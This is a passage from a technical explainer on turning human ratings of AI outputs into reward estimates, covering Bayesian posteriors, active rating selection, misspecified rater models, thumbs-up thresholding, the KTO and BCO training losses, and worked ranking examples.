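where r is now the list of ratings and I is the identity matrix. The inverse gives less weight to ratings that duplicate one another, so five ratings of nearly identical explanations reveal less about a new one than five ratings spread around it.

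Benavoli illustrates the effect of more data with an imaginary woman, Alice, who compares pairs of room temperatures. After 19 comparisons, it is unclear from the posterior whether she prefers 20 degrees to 18. After 40, it is nearly certain that she does, although she never compared those two temperatures directly.

The ratings themselves do not appear in the formula for the variance, so if two almost identical explanations get a 1 and a 10, the reported uncertainty is the same as if both had got a 5. The conflict affects the uncertainty only if the developer re-estimates s² and ℓ, usually by choosing the values that make the observed ratings most probable.

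The method also depends on a distance measure that reflects utility. An explanation that makes the false claim about fixed-rate mortgages may share nearly all its wording with a correct one. If the features mostly record topic and wording, the Gaussian process will give the two almost the same utility, with little uncertainty.

### Thumbs up and other coarse ratings

The simple formulas require numerical ratings with bell-curve noise, so they do not apply to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings or to ordinal models. For example, multiplying a bell-curve prior by the probability of a thumbs-up gives a lopsided curve, which those formulas cannot describe.

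The *Laplace approximation* replaces this curve with a bell curve that peaks at the same place and has the same curvature at the peak. For example, if u has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 10, the cutoff is 0, and the noise also has a variance of 10, then a rating matches the side of the cutoff that u is on 75% of the time. After one thumbs-up, the exact posterior has a mean of 1.78 and a standard deviation of 2.61, while the Laplace approximation gives 1.60 and 2.57. The approximate mean is too low because it sits at the peak, and the exact curve's longer right tail pulls its mean above the peak. A second thumbs-up raises the exact mean only to 2.68, because the first had already made another thumbs-up more likely.

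Sampling avoids the approximation by drawing thousands of possible utilities in proportion to their posterior probability and averaging over them. It is more accurate, but its slowness matters when a program has to update its estimates after every rating.

### Choosing what to rate next

One more rating would reduce the posterior variance from 1.33 to 0.80 for the explanation with a single rating of 10, but only from 0.098 to 0.093 for the explanation with twenty ratings. The first reduction is more than a hundred times larger, so a developer who wants to learn about utilities in general should collect the next rating for the explanation that has only one.

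In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) used this idea to teach a robot hand to pick up a box of metal bars. A human expert rated grasps between −1000 and 1000, and a Gaussian process predicted the rating from the forces on the fingertips. After every 15 grasps, the program selected the one most likely to beat the best so far. The expert rated that grasp only if the standard deviation of its predicted rating was more than three times the estimated noise in the expert's ratings. Otherwise, the program used the predicted rating.

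The robot learned a good grasp in all three trials of about 150 attempts, using 6, 12 and 27 ratings. The third trial took 27 because a thumb joint failed partway through and the robot had to find a different grip. The new grips produced forces unlike any that the expert had rated, so the uncertainty rose and the program requested more ratings. Daniel and colleagues also used the function from the first trial to train the robot to grasp a wooden pestle, which it learned to do with no new ratings. Three trials is a small sample, and fingertip forces are a much simpler description of an output than the features of a text.

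If the aim is to select the best outputs, rating the most uncertain ones wastes ratings, because an output's utility can be very uncertain even when the output is almost certainly not among the best. Motti Goldberger and Nils Rudi study this problem in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, where a decision-maker wants, say, the best 2 of 40 items. Each item's utility has a bell-curve prior, and raters either give an item a thumbs up or down or compare two items. The probability of each answer follows a probit model like the one in the thumbs-up example, which uses numbers from their paper.

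Asking for the judgement that would most improve an immediate selection can fail, because a single thumbs-up often cannot move an estimate far enough to change the selection. Every possible judgement may then have zero value, which leaves no basis for choosing one. Goldberger and Rudi instead set a utility threshold so that the expected number of items above it is the number they need. They add up how far each item's utility is expected to be on the wrong side of the threshold, and ask for the judgement that most reduces this total relative to its cost. Most of the judgements are therefore of uncertain items near the threshold. Ratings also reduce uncertainty about the average utility of all the items, but the method disregards this because raising every utility by the same amount doesn't change which items are best.

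Comparisons also link items that no rater has compared directly. Suppose A beats B and C beats D. If B then beats C, the estimate for A rises and the estimate for D falls. A later thumbs-up for B can change all four estimates.

In simulations, raters were right 75% of the time in ratings and 85% in comparisons. A rating cost 1, a comparison cost 2 or 3, and the budget was 4 per item. In the 40-item case, the method spent the first half of its budget mostly on ratings, at first spread almost evenly across items, and then moved to comparisons between items near the cutoff. Performance was measured by how far the chosen items' total utility fell short of that of the true best items. The obvious rule, even with the new method filling in whenever it got stuck, had a larger shortfall than the new method in 23 of 24 set-ups and was more than 30% worse in 16 of them. A version of the new method that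 used only ratings had 1.34 to 15.9 times the shortfall of the full method. Ratings were still worth including when comparisons cost 3, but added little when comparisons cost 2.

Goldberger and Rudi also replaced their bell-curve approximation of the posterior with 2,000 samples in each round. The approximation had increased the shortfall by 4% on average and by 13% at most, which is a reasonable tradeoff for speed. But the simulated items came from the same prior that the method assumed, and in most real applications the assumed prior will match less well.

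### Posteriors for large models

The time it takes to fit an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of ratings, so ten times as many ratings take a thousand times as long. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, avoid this by fitting an approximate posterior in steps, each using a different small sample of the data. The computation per step therefore doesn't grow with the dataset. Their method handled thousands of users and items, although the labels were comparisons rather than ratings.

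A reward model built on a language model can have 7 billion weights. Even a bell curve over them would need a covariance for every pair, about 25 billion billion numbers, so developers use rougher methods.

The simplest method is an ensemble. The developer trains several reward models that differ in their random starting weights and the order of the training data, and uses the spread in their scores for a response as the measure of uncertainty. This multiplies the compute needed for training. The models can also share a mistake, in which case their scores can be wrong but close together, and the measured uncertainty is too low.

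Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, leave the network's original weights fixed and train only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. They then apply the Laplace approximation to the adapters by measuring how sharply the fit worsens as the adapter weights move away from their best values. Some combinations of these weights can change a lot without making the fit much worse, and a response's score is uncertain if it depends heavily on those combinations. Each response gets a bell curve centred on its usual score, so, as with ridge regression, the method keeps the original estimate and adds a standard deviation.

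Yang and colleagues estimated uncertainty mainly to mark down responses with high but uncertain scores. Their training labels came from a larger reward model used in place of human raters, so the experiment does not show how well the method works with noisy human ratings.

More recent work separates noise in the judgements, which remains however much data the developer collects, from uncertainty about u, which more data can reduce. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a 2025 design that models both, using an ensemble and networks that output a distribution instead of a single score. It also proposes a reward model that infers a posterior over rewards from a few demonstrations included in its input.

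The amount of computation thus no longer rules out Bayesian methods, but the versions that need less computation lose some of the original appeal. The standard deviation follows exactly from the assumptions in the one-output case, but for a large network it also depends on which weights the developer treats as uncertain.

### The choice of prior

Another objection is that somebody has to choose the prior. The choice matters little when there are many ratings. If the prior mean were 4 instead of 6, the estimate for the explanation with twenty ratings would fall only from 8.93 to 8.88. But the estimate for the explanation with one rating would fall from 8.67 to 8.00, which could change a decision.

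Estimating m and v from the ratings of many outputs removes most of the arbitrariness, but the developer still has to decide which outputs to group together. Suppose one chatbot's answers are usually worth 8 and another's are usually worth 4. With a separate prior for each chatbot, the same text with the same rating gets a higher estimate if it comes from the first. That may be the best guess about the text, but it would favor the first chatbot in a contest between the two. Goldberger and Rudi suggest using the same prior for every item when the items are people, such as job applicants, and giving them different priors would raise ethical or legal concerns.

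### When the model of the rater is wrong

A wrong model of the rater is more serious than a poor prior, because more ratings do not correct it. The posterior variance depends on n, v and s², and it falls with every rating whether or not the raters are biased. Suppose the model assumes unbiased raters, but all of them overrate an answer by half a point. After 100 ratings, the posterior is centred about half a point too high, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The true utility is then more than three standard deviations below the centre, where the posterior puts almost no probability.

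The posterior is also too narrow when the ratings' errors are correlated but the formula treats them as independent. For twenty-five ratings whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, that formula gives a standard deviation of 0.28, but the correct figure is 0.64.

Underestimating raters' accuracy can also make the results worse. Goldberger and Rudi ran their method with assumed accuracies of 75% and 85% when the true ones were 85% and 90%. The shortfall was 41% larger than with the correct accuracies in problems with 80 items, and 74% larger in problems with 160. Good items got a thumbs-up more often than the model predicted, so the method became overconfident about them and started comparing them before it had rated enough of the others. Most of the other errors they tried, including wrong cutoffs, did much less damage.

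*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much error a wrong model of the person causes in general. The learner it studies infers a reward function from a person's actions by choosing the most probable one, without computing a posterior. The first result is that, however close the assumed model is to the person's true behaviour, there is a possible person for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible value. But the proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of exactly those actions that appear in the data, which a real person's biases are unlikely to do.

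Their second result gives an upper limit on the error. If the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least some minimum amount as the reward parameters vary, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit.

Ratings with bell-curve noise meet this condition. If raters have a half-point bias that the model omits, the limit is exactly half a point, so the bias passes into the estimate without growing. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are more sensitive to what the model omits. Suppose an answer is 4 noise standard deviations above the cutoff, so almost everyone likes it, but 1% of raters press the wrong button. The answer gets 99% thumbs-up. A model that leaves out wrong presses places it only 2.3 standard deviations above the cutoff, and more ratings would not correct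 this. The second result offers little protection here because the logarithm is almost flat.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy made the inferred rewards much worse. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength gave much better results than assuming only noise.

A developer who suspects a bias can therefore add it to the model, for example as

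r = u + b + error,

where b is the same for all raters of an answer and has its own bell-curve prior. If b has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the posterior standard deviation of u never falls below 0.49, however many ratings come in. The estimate is no more accurate than before, but it no longer claims a precision that it lacks.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) go further and infer preferences and systematic mistakes together, using choices instead of ratings. In one example, a woman taking the shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop near the end and goes in. Random noise alone doesn't explain this well, because a shorter route led to another branch of the donut shop. Evans and colleagues allow for temptation by dividing the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how strongly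 distance reduces value.

Suppose k = 1, the café is worth 10 and the donuts are worth 7. At first, the café is four steps away and counts as 10/5 = 2, while the donut shop is three steps away and counts as 7/4 = 1.75, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donuts count as 7 and the café, now one step away, counts as 10/2 = 5, so she stops for donuts even though she values the café more.

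The program starts with a prior over utilities, the strength of temptation, the amount of noise and the person's beliefs, such as whether a noodle shop is open. It computes a joint posterior over these from the person's routes. In one case, the person ate donuts two times out of three, and the program still gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version without temptation inferred a preference for donuts. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to judge explanations of two such routes, the people also gave the highest scores to explanations that involved temptation.

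The same approach could in principle allow for raters who are swayed by a confident tone, but ratings alone may not reveal what the raters value. Adding a point to b and subtracting one from u leaves the probability of every rating unchanged. Raters who value confidence for its own sake would therefore produce the same scores as raters whom it misleads, and only the prior can distinguish them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Evans and colleagues make progress by assuming particular kinds of mistake and observing people in situations where those mistakes lead to different choices. For the mortgage explanations, a developer could tell some raters which statements are false and see whether their scores for the confident answers fall.

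## Sorting outputs into liked and disliked

Regression and the Bayesian formulas both use the size of a rating, so a 9 raises the estimate more than an 8 does. Sorting uses only which side of a cutoff the rating falls on. With a cutoff of 7, an 8 and a 9 both count as "liked". A classifier then learns to predict whether raters will like a new output.

One argument for sorting is that it is easy for raters. Someone who has just read the mortgage explanation can usually say whether it was good, but may hesitate between a 7 and an 8. Two-way answers are also quick to give. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 20 people judged short clips of simulated robots, spending 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing them in pairs. They averaged about 14 ratings a minute but fewer than 9 comparisons, and they found rating less demanding. The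 study did not time ratings on a longer scale, so it is unknown how much time sorting saves over a 10-point form.

Small differences between scores may also be mostly noise. Suppose, as before, that the explanations' utilities have a variance of 4 and the rating noise has a variance of 2. If one explanation gets an 8 and another gets a 7, the first is truly better only about 66% of the time. With a four-point gap, this rises to about 95%. A cutoff discards many of the small gaps, but it also discards some large ones, such as the gap between an 8 and a 10 when the cutoff is 7. A later section covers how much information this loses overall.

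### Three practices

Thresholding can mean any of three things:

- **Cutting stored scores.** The developer has scores and converts them to two classes before training. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, did this with helpfulness scores, counting a 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down.
- **Asking only for thumbs.** The form offers two answers, as in many chatbots. Netflix switched from five stars to thumbs in 2017.
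- **Cutting at the decision.** The developer fits the full scores and applies a cutoff only when there is something to decide, such as whether to show an answer to a customer.

Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are easier and cheaper to collect than scores from 1 to 10, but that is no reason to convert scores a developer already has into likes and dislikes. Noise in the scores justifies giving small differences little weight, but not discarding them. A better reason to convert the scores is that the steps of the scale may be unequal, and a classifier doesn't require the distance between an 8 and a 9. However, an ordinal model doesn't require it either, and it uses all the categories.

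### The probability of a like

With only one cutoff, the ordinal model becomes

P(liked) = F((u − c)/s),

where F(t) is the probability that bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1 is below t. If c = 7 and s = 1, the probabilities are:

| Utility u | Probability of a like |
|---|---|
| 6 | 15.9% |
| 7 | 50.0% |
| 8 | 84.1% |
| 9 | 97.7% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

A single like is therefore weak evidence of whether an answer is worth 8 or 10, but the probability of a like rises with utility over the whole range. A classifier estimates this probability. Its training loss is −log p if the rater liked the output and −log(1 − p) if not, where p is the predicted probability. If raters like 84% of answers of a certain kind, predicting 84% for those answers gives the lowest average loss.

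Ranking outputs by p ranks them by utility, provided that c and s are the same for all outputs. The noise doesn't have to follow a bell curve, because any F that keeps rising preserves the order. If the noise does follow a bell curve, the developer can also recover each output's distance from the cutoff. An 84.1% chance of a like means that the output lies one noise standard deviation above the cutoff, and a 97.7% chance means two. Most classifiers use σ instead of the bell curve, and their raw score, the *logit*, is log(p/(1 − p)), which also rises with p and so gives the same order.

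This method works only because the ratings are noisy. If s were 0, raters would always mark an answer above 7 as liked, so an 8 would look the same as a 10.

A classifier can rank a worse answer above a better one when raters disagree more about some answers than others. Suppose the cutoff is 7 and one answer is worth 8.5, but opinions of it vary widely, with s = 1.5. It lies 1.5/1.5 = 1 standard deviation above the cutoff, so 84% of raters like it. Another answer is worth 8, with s = 0.5, so it lies two standard deviations above the cutoff and 98% like it. The classifier therefore ranks the second answer higher, and in general it favours answers that raters agree about when they are above the cutoff. Below the cutoff, it favours answers that raters disagree about. For example, an answer worth 5.5 with s = 1.5 gets 16% likes, while one worth 6 with s = 0.5 gets only 2%.

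### Cutting early or late

A developer who keeps the full scores can change the cutoff later, for example from 7 to 9, and sort the answers again. A developer who kept only likes can't recover the scores, and has to infer which answers are above 9 from how often raters liked similar ones. That inference depends heavily on the assumed shape of the noise.

Keeping the scores also lets the developer treat some mistakes as worse than others. Suppose an explanation is good if it is worth more than 8, and showing a bad one is three times as bad as withholding a good one. The developer should then show an explanation only if the probability that it is good is at least 3/(3 + 1) = 75%. In the earlier example, the explanation with a single rating of 10 had a posterior mean of 8.67 and a standard deviation of 1.15, so the probability that it is good is 72%, and the developer should withhold it. For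 the explanation with twenty ratings averaging 9, the probability is over 99%, so the developer should show it. If the two mistakes later become equally bad, the threshold falls to 50% and the developer should show both explanations, with no retraining needed.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, makes a related argument about when to apply a user's priorities. A developer can build them into training, for example by giving some errors more weight, or train a model to predict plain probabilities and apply the priorities afterwards, as in the 75% rule. If training were perfect, both would lead to the same decisions. But real training also penalises complexity, which pulls predictions towards the middle, and changing the weights changes which distinctions the model learns. If a model gives nearly the same score to outputs with a 60% and a 90%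 chance of being good, no later cutoff can separate them.

Gans proves that, under certain conditions, training without priorities is at least as good for every later decision as training with them. The main condition is that building in priorities reduces the benefit of making fine distinctions during training. This condition can fail under some common ways of weighting errors, so a developer would have to check it. The proof also assumes that the resulting models can be ranked by how informative they are, and that the predicted outcome has only two possible values.

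There is also an exception for users who cannot apply the decision rule well. A busy support team may make better use of a simple "show" or "don't show" than of a probability, but the developer can give them that answer and still keep the scores. Gans writes about training losses, not rating scales, so the proof doesn't directly cover splitting scores into liked and disliked. The analogy is still good, because both early steps can remove distinctions that a later decision needs.

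### Choosing the cutoff

A fixed cutoff is the simplest choice, but it can make the classes very uneven. If ratings average 6 and have a variance of 6 (4 from utility and 2 from noise), a cutoff of 6 splits them in half, while a cutoff of 8 leaves only 21% liked. The balance also shifts as the system improves. Once the average rises to 9, a cutoff of 6 puts 89% of ratings in the liked class, leaving the classifier few disliked outputs to learn from.

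The imbalance can also differ between tasks. When Jung and colleagues counted only 5s as likes, GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to open-ended conversational prompts split fairly evenly, but its answers to factual questions got far fewer likes. A classifier trained on such labels can do well partly by recognising the type of prompt, but this doesn't help it tell which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

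Another option is to use each rater's own average as the cutoff. Suppose a strict rater gives five answers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, while a lenient one gives the same answers 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. If 7 or more counts as liked, the strict rater likes two of them and the lenient rater likes four. If the cutoff is each rater's average (6 and 8), both like the same two. This keeps the classes roughly balanced but loses the overall level of the ratings, as comparisons do. A rater who sees five terrible answers will still be counted as liking those rated above the average. The cutoff is also noisy for raters with few ratings. The average of four ratings with variance 6 has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. A later section examines whether raters really do differ in their cutoffs.

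Neither choice helps with answers near the boundary, where most of the wrong labels are. With a cutoff of 6 and noise of variance 2, an answer worth 6.5 gets the wrong label 36% of the time, while an answer worth 9 gets it less than 2% of the time. Across all the explanations in the example, about 20% of the labels are wrong.

A developer can avoid many of these errors by dropping the middle scores. Leaving out ratings between 5 and 7 removes 32% of the data and cuts the share of wrong labels from 20% to 11%. The probabilities stay in the same order but become too extreme. An answer worth 6.5 gets a rating above 6 about 64% of the time, but 71% of its remaining ratings are likes. The classifier is also trained on fewer of the borderline answers that are hardest to classify. Dropping the middle scores therefore makes more sense for ranking outputs than for deciding which ones are good enough.

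### KTO and BCO

Likes and dislikes can also train a language model directly, without a separate reward model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), and Jung and colleagues followed with Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO). Both use the same reward, r, as direct preference optimization, so a positive r means training has made an output more likely. Each compares r with a reference point, z, which serves as the cutoff c. Training pushes the rewards of liked outputs above z and those of disliked outputs below it.

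KTO is based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. In KTO, z is the average reward of the outputs that the model currently produces. Generating fresh outputs at every step would be slow, so the method estimates z from the current batch of training examples:

1. It matches each prompt with an output that belongs to a different prompt.
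2. It computes the rewards of these mismatched outputs and averages them.
3. If the average is negative, it uses 0 instead.

Ethayarajh and colleagues use mismatched outputs because matched ones are often in the dataset for being especially good or bad, so their rewards are unusually large. Raising the rewards of unrelated outputs along with those of liked ones doesn't lower the loss, because the reference point z rises too and the liked outputs end up no further above it. When both classes have equal weight, the loss is 1 − σ(r − z) for a liked output and 1 − σ(z − r) for a disliked one.

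BCO uses the ordinary classifier loss, −log σ(r − z) for a liked output and −log σ(z − r) for a disliked one, and sets z halfway between the average rewards of liked and disliked outputs. Jung and colleagues prove that the classifier's combined loss for a liked and a disliked answer to the same prompt is always larger than the loss in direct preference optimization, which depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Reducing the classifier loss therefore also limits the comparison loss. They derive the choice of z by proving that the midpoint brings the two losses as close together as possible. For example, if the liked answer has a reward of 3 and the disliked answer has a reward of 1, the comparison loss is −log σ(3 − 1) = 0.13. The classifier's combined loss is 1.36 if z = 0 and 0.63 if z is at the midpoint, 2.

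The two reference points can be far apart. Suppose the average reward is 4 for liked outputs, 2 for disliked outputs and −1 for mismatched ones. KTO then sets z at 0 and BCO sets it at 3. Disliked outputs should fall below z, but one with a reward of 2 does so only under BCO.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* that BCO's reference point, z, drifts towards the larger class when it is estimated jointly within each batch. For example, if a batch contains one liked output with a reward of 4 and nine disliked outputs with a reward of 2, the batch average is 2.2, while the midpoint between the class averages is 3. To prevent this drift, they keep a separate running average for each class and take the midpoint of the two. The imbalance matters in their work because they treat one user's own writing as liked and the much larger body of other users'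 writing as disliked.

Wrong labels also affect KTO and BCO differently. If a liked output's reward is 5 below the reference point, BCO pushes it up with strength 1 − σ(−5), or 0.993. KTO pushes it up with strength σ(−5) × (1 − σ(−5)), or 0.007, about 150 times weaker. If somebody pressed thumbs-up by accident, the mistake has little effect under KTO but a large one under BCO. If the label is right and the example is merely difficult, however, the model learns almost nothing from it under KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and expect direct preference optimization to work better than KTO when comparisons contain little noise and few contradictions.

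Both methods correct for uneven classes. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting the classes so that the total weight of the likes is 1 to 1.5 times that of the dislikes. With 100 likes and 1,000 dislikes, each like would count 10 to 15 times as much as a dislike. BCO corrects for differences between prompts. It trains a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether an example is a like, and weights each dislike by the predicted odds of a like. If a type of prompt has 20 likes and 80 dislikes, each dislike gets a weight of 20/80 = 0.25, so the dislikes count as much in total as the likes.

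KTO performed as well as or better than direct preference optimization on language models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one experiment, it raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems to 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for direct preference optimization. With only one answer per prompt, which halved the data, it still reached 50.0%. However, most of the labels came from splitting comparisons and counting the winner as liked and the loser as disliked. A "liked" answer could therefore be the better of two bad ones, since no rater had judged it against a cutoff. The results show that the training method works with two classes, but they are weaker evidence about real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For data with scores, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest splitting at a threshold and giving more weight to extreme scores, but they did not test this.

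Jung and colleagues trained on scores cut into two classes, from the public dataset UltraFeedback. A small model trained with the plain classifier loss beat GPT-3.5-turbo's answers 12.2% of the time, as judged by GPT-4. Moving the reference point to the midpoint raised this to 13.8%, weighting by prompt instead raised it to 14.8%, and doing both raised it to 16.2%. BCO also did better than KTO in these experiments, and in two cases KTO did not improve the smaller of two models at all. But Jung and colleagues trained every method with the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. That rate was a fifth of the one Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend as a starting point for KTO, which may explain some of BCO's advantage. Neither team compared two classes with a method that used the full scores, so these experiments don't show whether cutting the scores helped or hurt.

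### Pass or fail labels for video

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong et al., 2025) tested whether people give two-way labels more consistently than comparisons. Five annotators judged AI-generated videos one at a time as pass or fail, and also judged them in pairs. They agreed 77% of the time on single videos and 55% of the time on pairs. Some of this difference is due to chance, because random answers match more often when there are fewer options. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, gave closer scores of 0.49 for single videos and 0.35 for pairs.

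This supports asking for pass or fail instead of comparisons, at least for the qualities in the study: whether bodies were deformed, whether motion obeyed physics and whether the video matched its prompt. These are closer to matters of fact than whether somebody likes a video. Lian and colleagues did not test pass/fail labels against a five-level scale. In one trial from an earlier project they cite, annotators who scored videos on a scale with several levels had a kappa below 0.1, but the videos and instructions were different, so the two numbers are hard to compare.

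Lian and colleagues collected pass/fail labels but trained their main reward model on pairs. They paired videos that passed with videos that failed, often from different prompts, and fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model. This model was right about 78.5% of the time, compared with 76.0% for a plain classifier, and its average score gap between good and bad videos was about twice as large (3.72 against 1.75). Adding the classifier loss to the pairwise loss left accuracy about the same but narrowed the gap to 2.97, and a video generator trained with the combined-loss reward model did slightly worse on an automatic benchmark.

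Lian and colleagues think the classifier loss squeezes scores towards two points and so hides finer differences. That may have happened, but a classifier doesn't have to do this. If each video passes with probability σ(f), and exactly one of two videos passes, the probability that it is video A is σ(f_A − f_B). This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so with enough data, fitting the passes and fails directly should give the same score differences as fitting pairs made from them. Making pairs adds no information about the videos. The larger gap more likely comes from details of the training.

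Lian and colleagues added one assumption, that two passing videos are equally good. Their loss treats such a pair as a tie, which pulls the scores of passing videos together and stops the reward model from giving a few of them extreme scores. For a quality like having the right number of fingers, a pass may well mean that nothing is wrong. They recommend against using ties when a pass means only that the video met a subjective standard, because some passing videos are then much better than others. Their method also does not treat two failing videos as tied, since one can be far more deformed than the other. When they tried treating failures as ties, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 77.8% and the resulting generator's benchmark score fell from 0.90 to 0.87.

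### More than two classes

White and colleagues developed a version of the method that allows any number of classes, such as bad, neutral and good. A reward model predicts the total reward of each clip, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the program sets the boundaries so that each class contains as many clips as the rater put in it. If the rater called 30 clips bad, 50 neutral and 20 good, the program sorts all 100 by predicted reward and puts the boundaries midway between the 30th and 31st clips and between the 80th and 81st. Individual clips may still be in the wrong class. The program updates the boundaries as the predictions change during training.

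For a clip with predicted reward R, the probability of a class with boundaries a and b is proportional to

exp(−k × (R − a) × (R − b)),

where a larger k means less noise in the labels. Suppose the boundaries are at 0.3 and 0.8 and k = 30. A clip with R = 0.5 lies well inside the middle class and has a 99% chance of being rated neutral. A clip with R = 0.3 lies on the boundary, so bad and neutral are equally likely. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make the observed ratings more probable.

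To see how many classes work best, one author rated clips of a simulated cheetah using between 2 and 8 classes, with three runs for each number. Performance was better with 3 to 7 classes than with 2 or 8. White and colleagues suggest that a person can attach a clear meaning to a few classes but not to many. This evidence is thin because it comes from one expert rater on one task. In tests with simulated raters, more classes helped on one task and hurt on another. In the study with 20 participants, who used only two classes, ratings led to performance similar to or better than what comparisons produced in the same amount of time.

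Adding classes doesn't solve the problem of imbalance. As the robot improves, more of its clips end up in the top classes, and the model learns little about differences within them. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings, to find out quickly what is good and bad, and then using comparisons to separate clips of similar quality. Netflix instead added another class, introducing a double thumbs-up in 2022 to let viewers separate the titles they loved from those they liked.

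## The same ratings fitted three ways

Output A has one rating, 9 out of 10, and output B has four: 8, 7, 9 and 8. Outputs of this kind have an average utility of m = 6 with variance v = 1, and each rating has independent bell-curve noise with variance s² = 1. These five ratings can put A first, B first or produce a tie, depending on how the developer uses them.

### Averages and posterior means

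A regression that fits a separate number to each output, with no features and no penalty, gives the plain averages. A gets 9 and B gets 8, so A comes first.

The posterior mean accounts for the number of ratings. Because v and s² are equal here, the prior counts as one extra rating of 6. A's posterior mean is (9 + 6)/2 = 7.5, with a variance of 0.5, and B's is (8 + 7 + 9 + 8 + 6)/5 = 7.6, with a variance of 0.2. B now comes first, but the difference between the two utilities has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so there is a 45% chance that A's utility is higher. *Social Success of Perfumes* (2019) uses the same kind of weighted score for perfumes with few ratings, pulling each score towards the average for perfumes with many.

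B's lead depends on the noise variance s². The posterior means are 6 + 3/(1 + s²) for A and 6 + 8/(4 + s²) for B, which are equal when s² = 0.8. At s² = 0.25, A leads by 8.4 to 7.9, and at s² = 4, B leads by 7.0 to 6.6. A developer who guesses s² instead of running a retest could therefore rank either one first.

Both methods also distort a longer list of top outputs. Suppose half of a large set of outputs have one rating each and the other half have four. The share of each half that scores above 8 is:

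| Measure | Outputs with one rating | Outputs with four ratings |
|---|---|---|
| True utility | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Average rating | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Posterior mean | 0.2% | 1.3% |

A list based on average ratings contains too many outputs with one rating, because noise easily pushes a single rating above 8. A list based on posterior means contains too few of them, because shrinkage pulls their estimates further towards 6. Henderson and Newton (2013), in *Making the cut*, describe both patterns in problems such as ranking genes, and credit the second to *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading* (1999). The posterior mean still has the lowest expected squared error for each output on its own, but selecting outputs by their posterior means does not give the best estimate of which ones belong on the list.

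### Counting likes

Turning the ratings into likes and dislikes doesn't remove the problem of small numbers. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, a guide for web programmers, points out that an item with 2 likes out of 2 has a higher share of likes than one with 100 out of 101. A common remedy is to estimate the share as

(likes + 1) / (ratings + 2),

which gives 0.75 for the first item and 0.98 for the second. This is the posterior mean of the share if every share from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. *Wiki surveys* (2012) describes a voting website that applied the same formula to wins and losses in pairwise votes, because a fuller statistical model was too slow to update live. The two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.95.

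For A and B, the result depends on which ratings count as likes:

| "Liked" means | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 0.67 | 0.83 | B |
| 8 or more | 0.67 | 0.67 | Tie |
| 9 or more | 0.67 | 0.33 | A |

A's only rating counts as a like in every row, so its score stays the same. B has four likes at the lowest cutoff, three at the next and one at the highest. If only a 10 counted as a like, neither output would have any likes, but A would still score higher, at 0.33 to B's 0.17, because one dislike is weaker evidence than four.

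The tie at 8 comes partly from the formula, which in effect gives each output one extra like and one extra dislike. With an average rating of 6 and a total variance of 2, only about 14% of whole-number ratings would be 8 or more, not the half that this even split assumes. If the two extra ratings are instead split into 0.29 likes and 1.71 dislikes, the estimates become 0.43 for A and 0.55 for B, so B leads.

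### The chance of exceeding a cutoff

A developer who kept the scores can instead compute the posterior probability that each output's true utility is above the cutoff. At a cutoff of 7, A's posterior mean is 0.5 points above the cutoff, or 0.71 of its standard deviations, and B's is 0.6 points above, or 1.34 of its standard deviations. The probabilities for several cutoffs are:

| Cutoff | A | B |
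|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 0.017 | 0.001 |

The top-ranked output changes at a cutoff of about 7.8. These probabilities measure something different from the share of likes. With a cutoff of 9, A's estimated share of likes is 0.67, but the chance that A's true value is above 9 is less than 2%. The estimated share is based on one like and a prior that doesn't account for how rare such good outputs are.

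A is more likely to exceed 8 because it is more uncertain. If both outputs had a posterior mean of 7.5 and kept their standard deviations, A would be less likely than the other output to exceed 7 (76% against 87%) but more likely to exceed 8 (24% against 13%). A developer who maximises the probability of exceeding a cutoff therefore prefers less uncertainty when the estimates are above the cutoff and more when they are below it.

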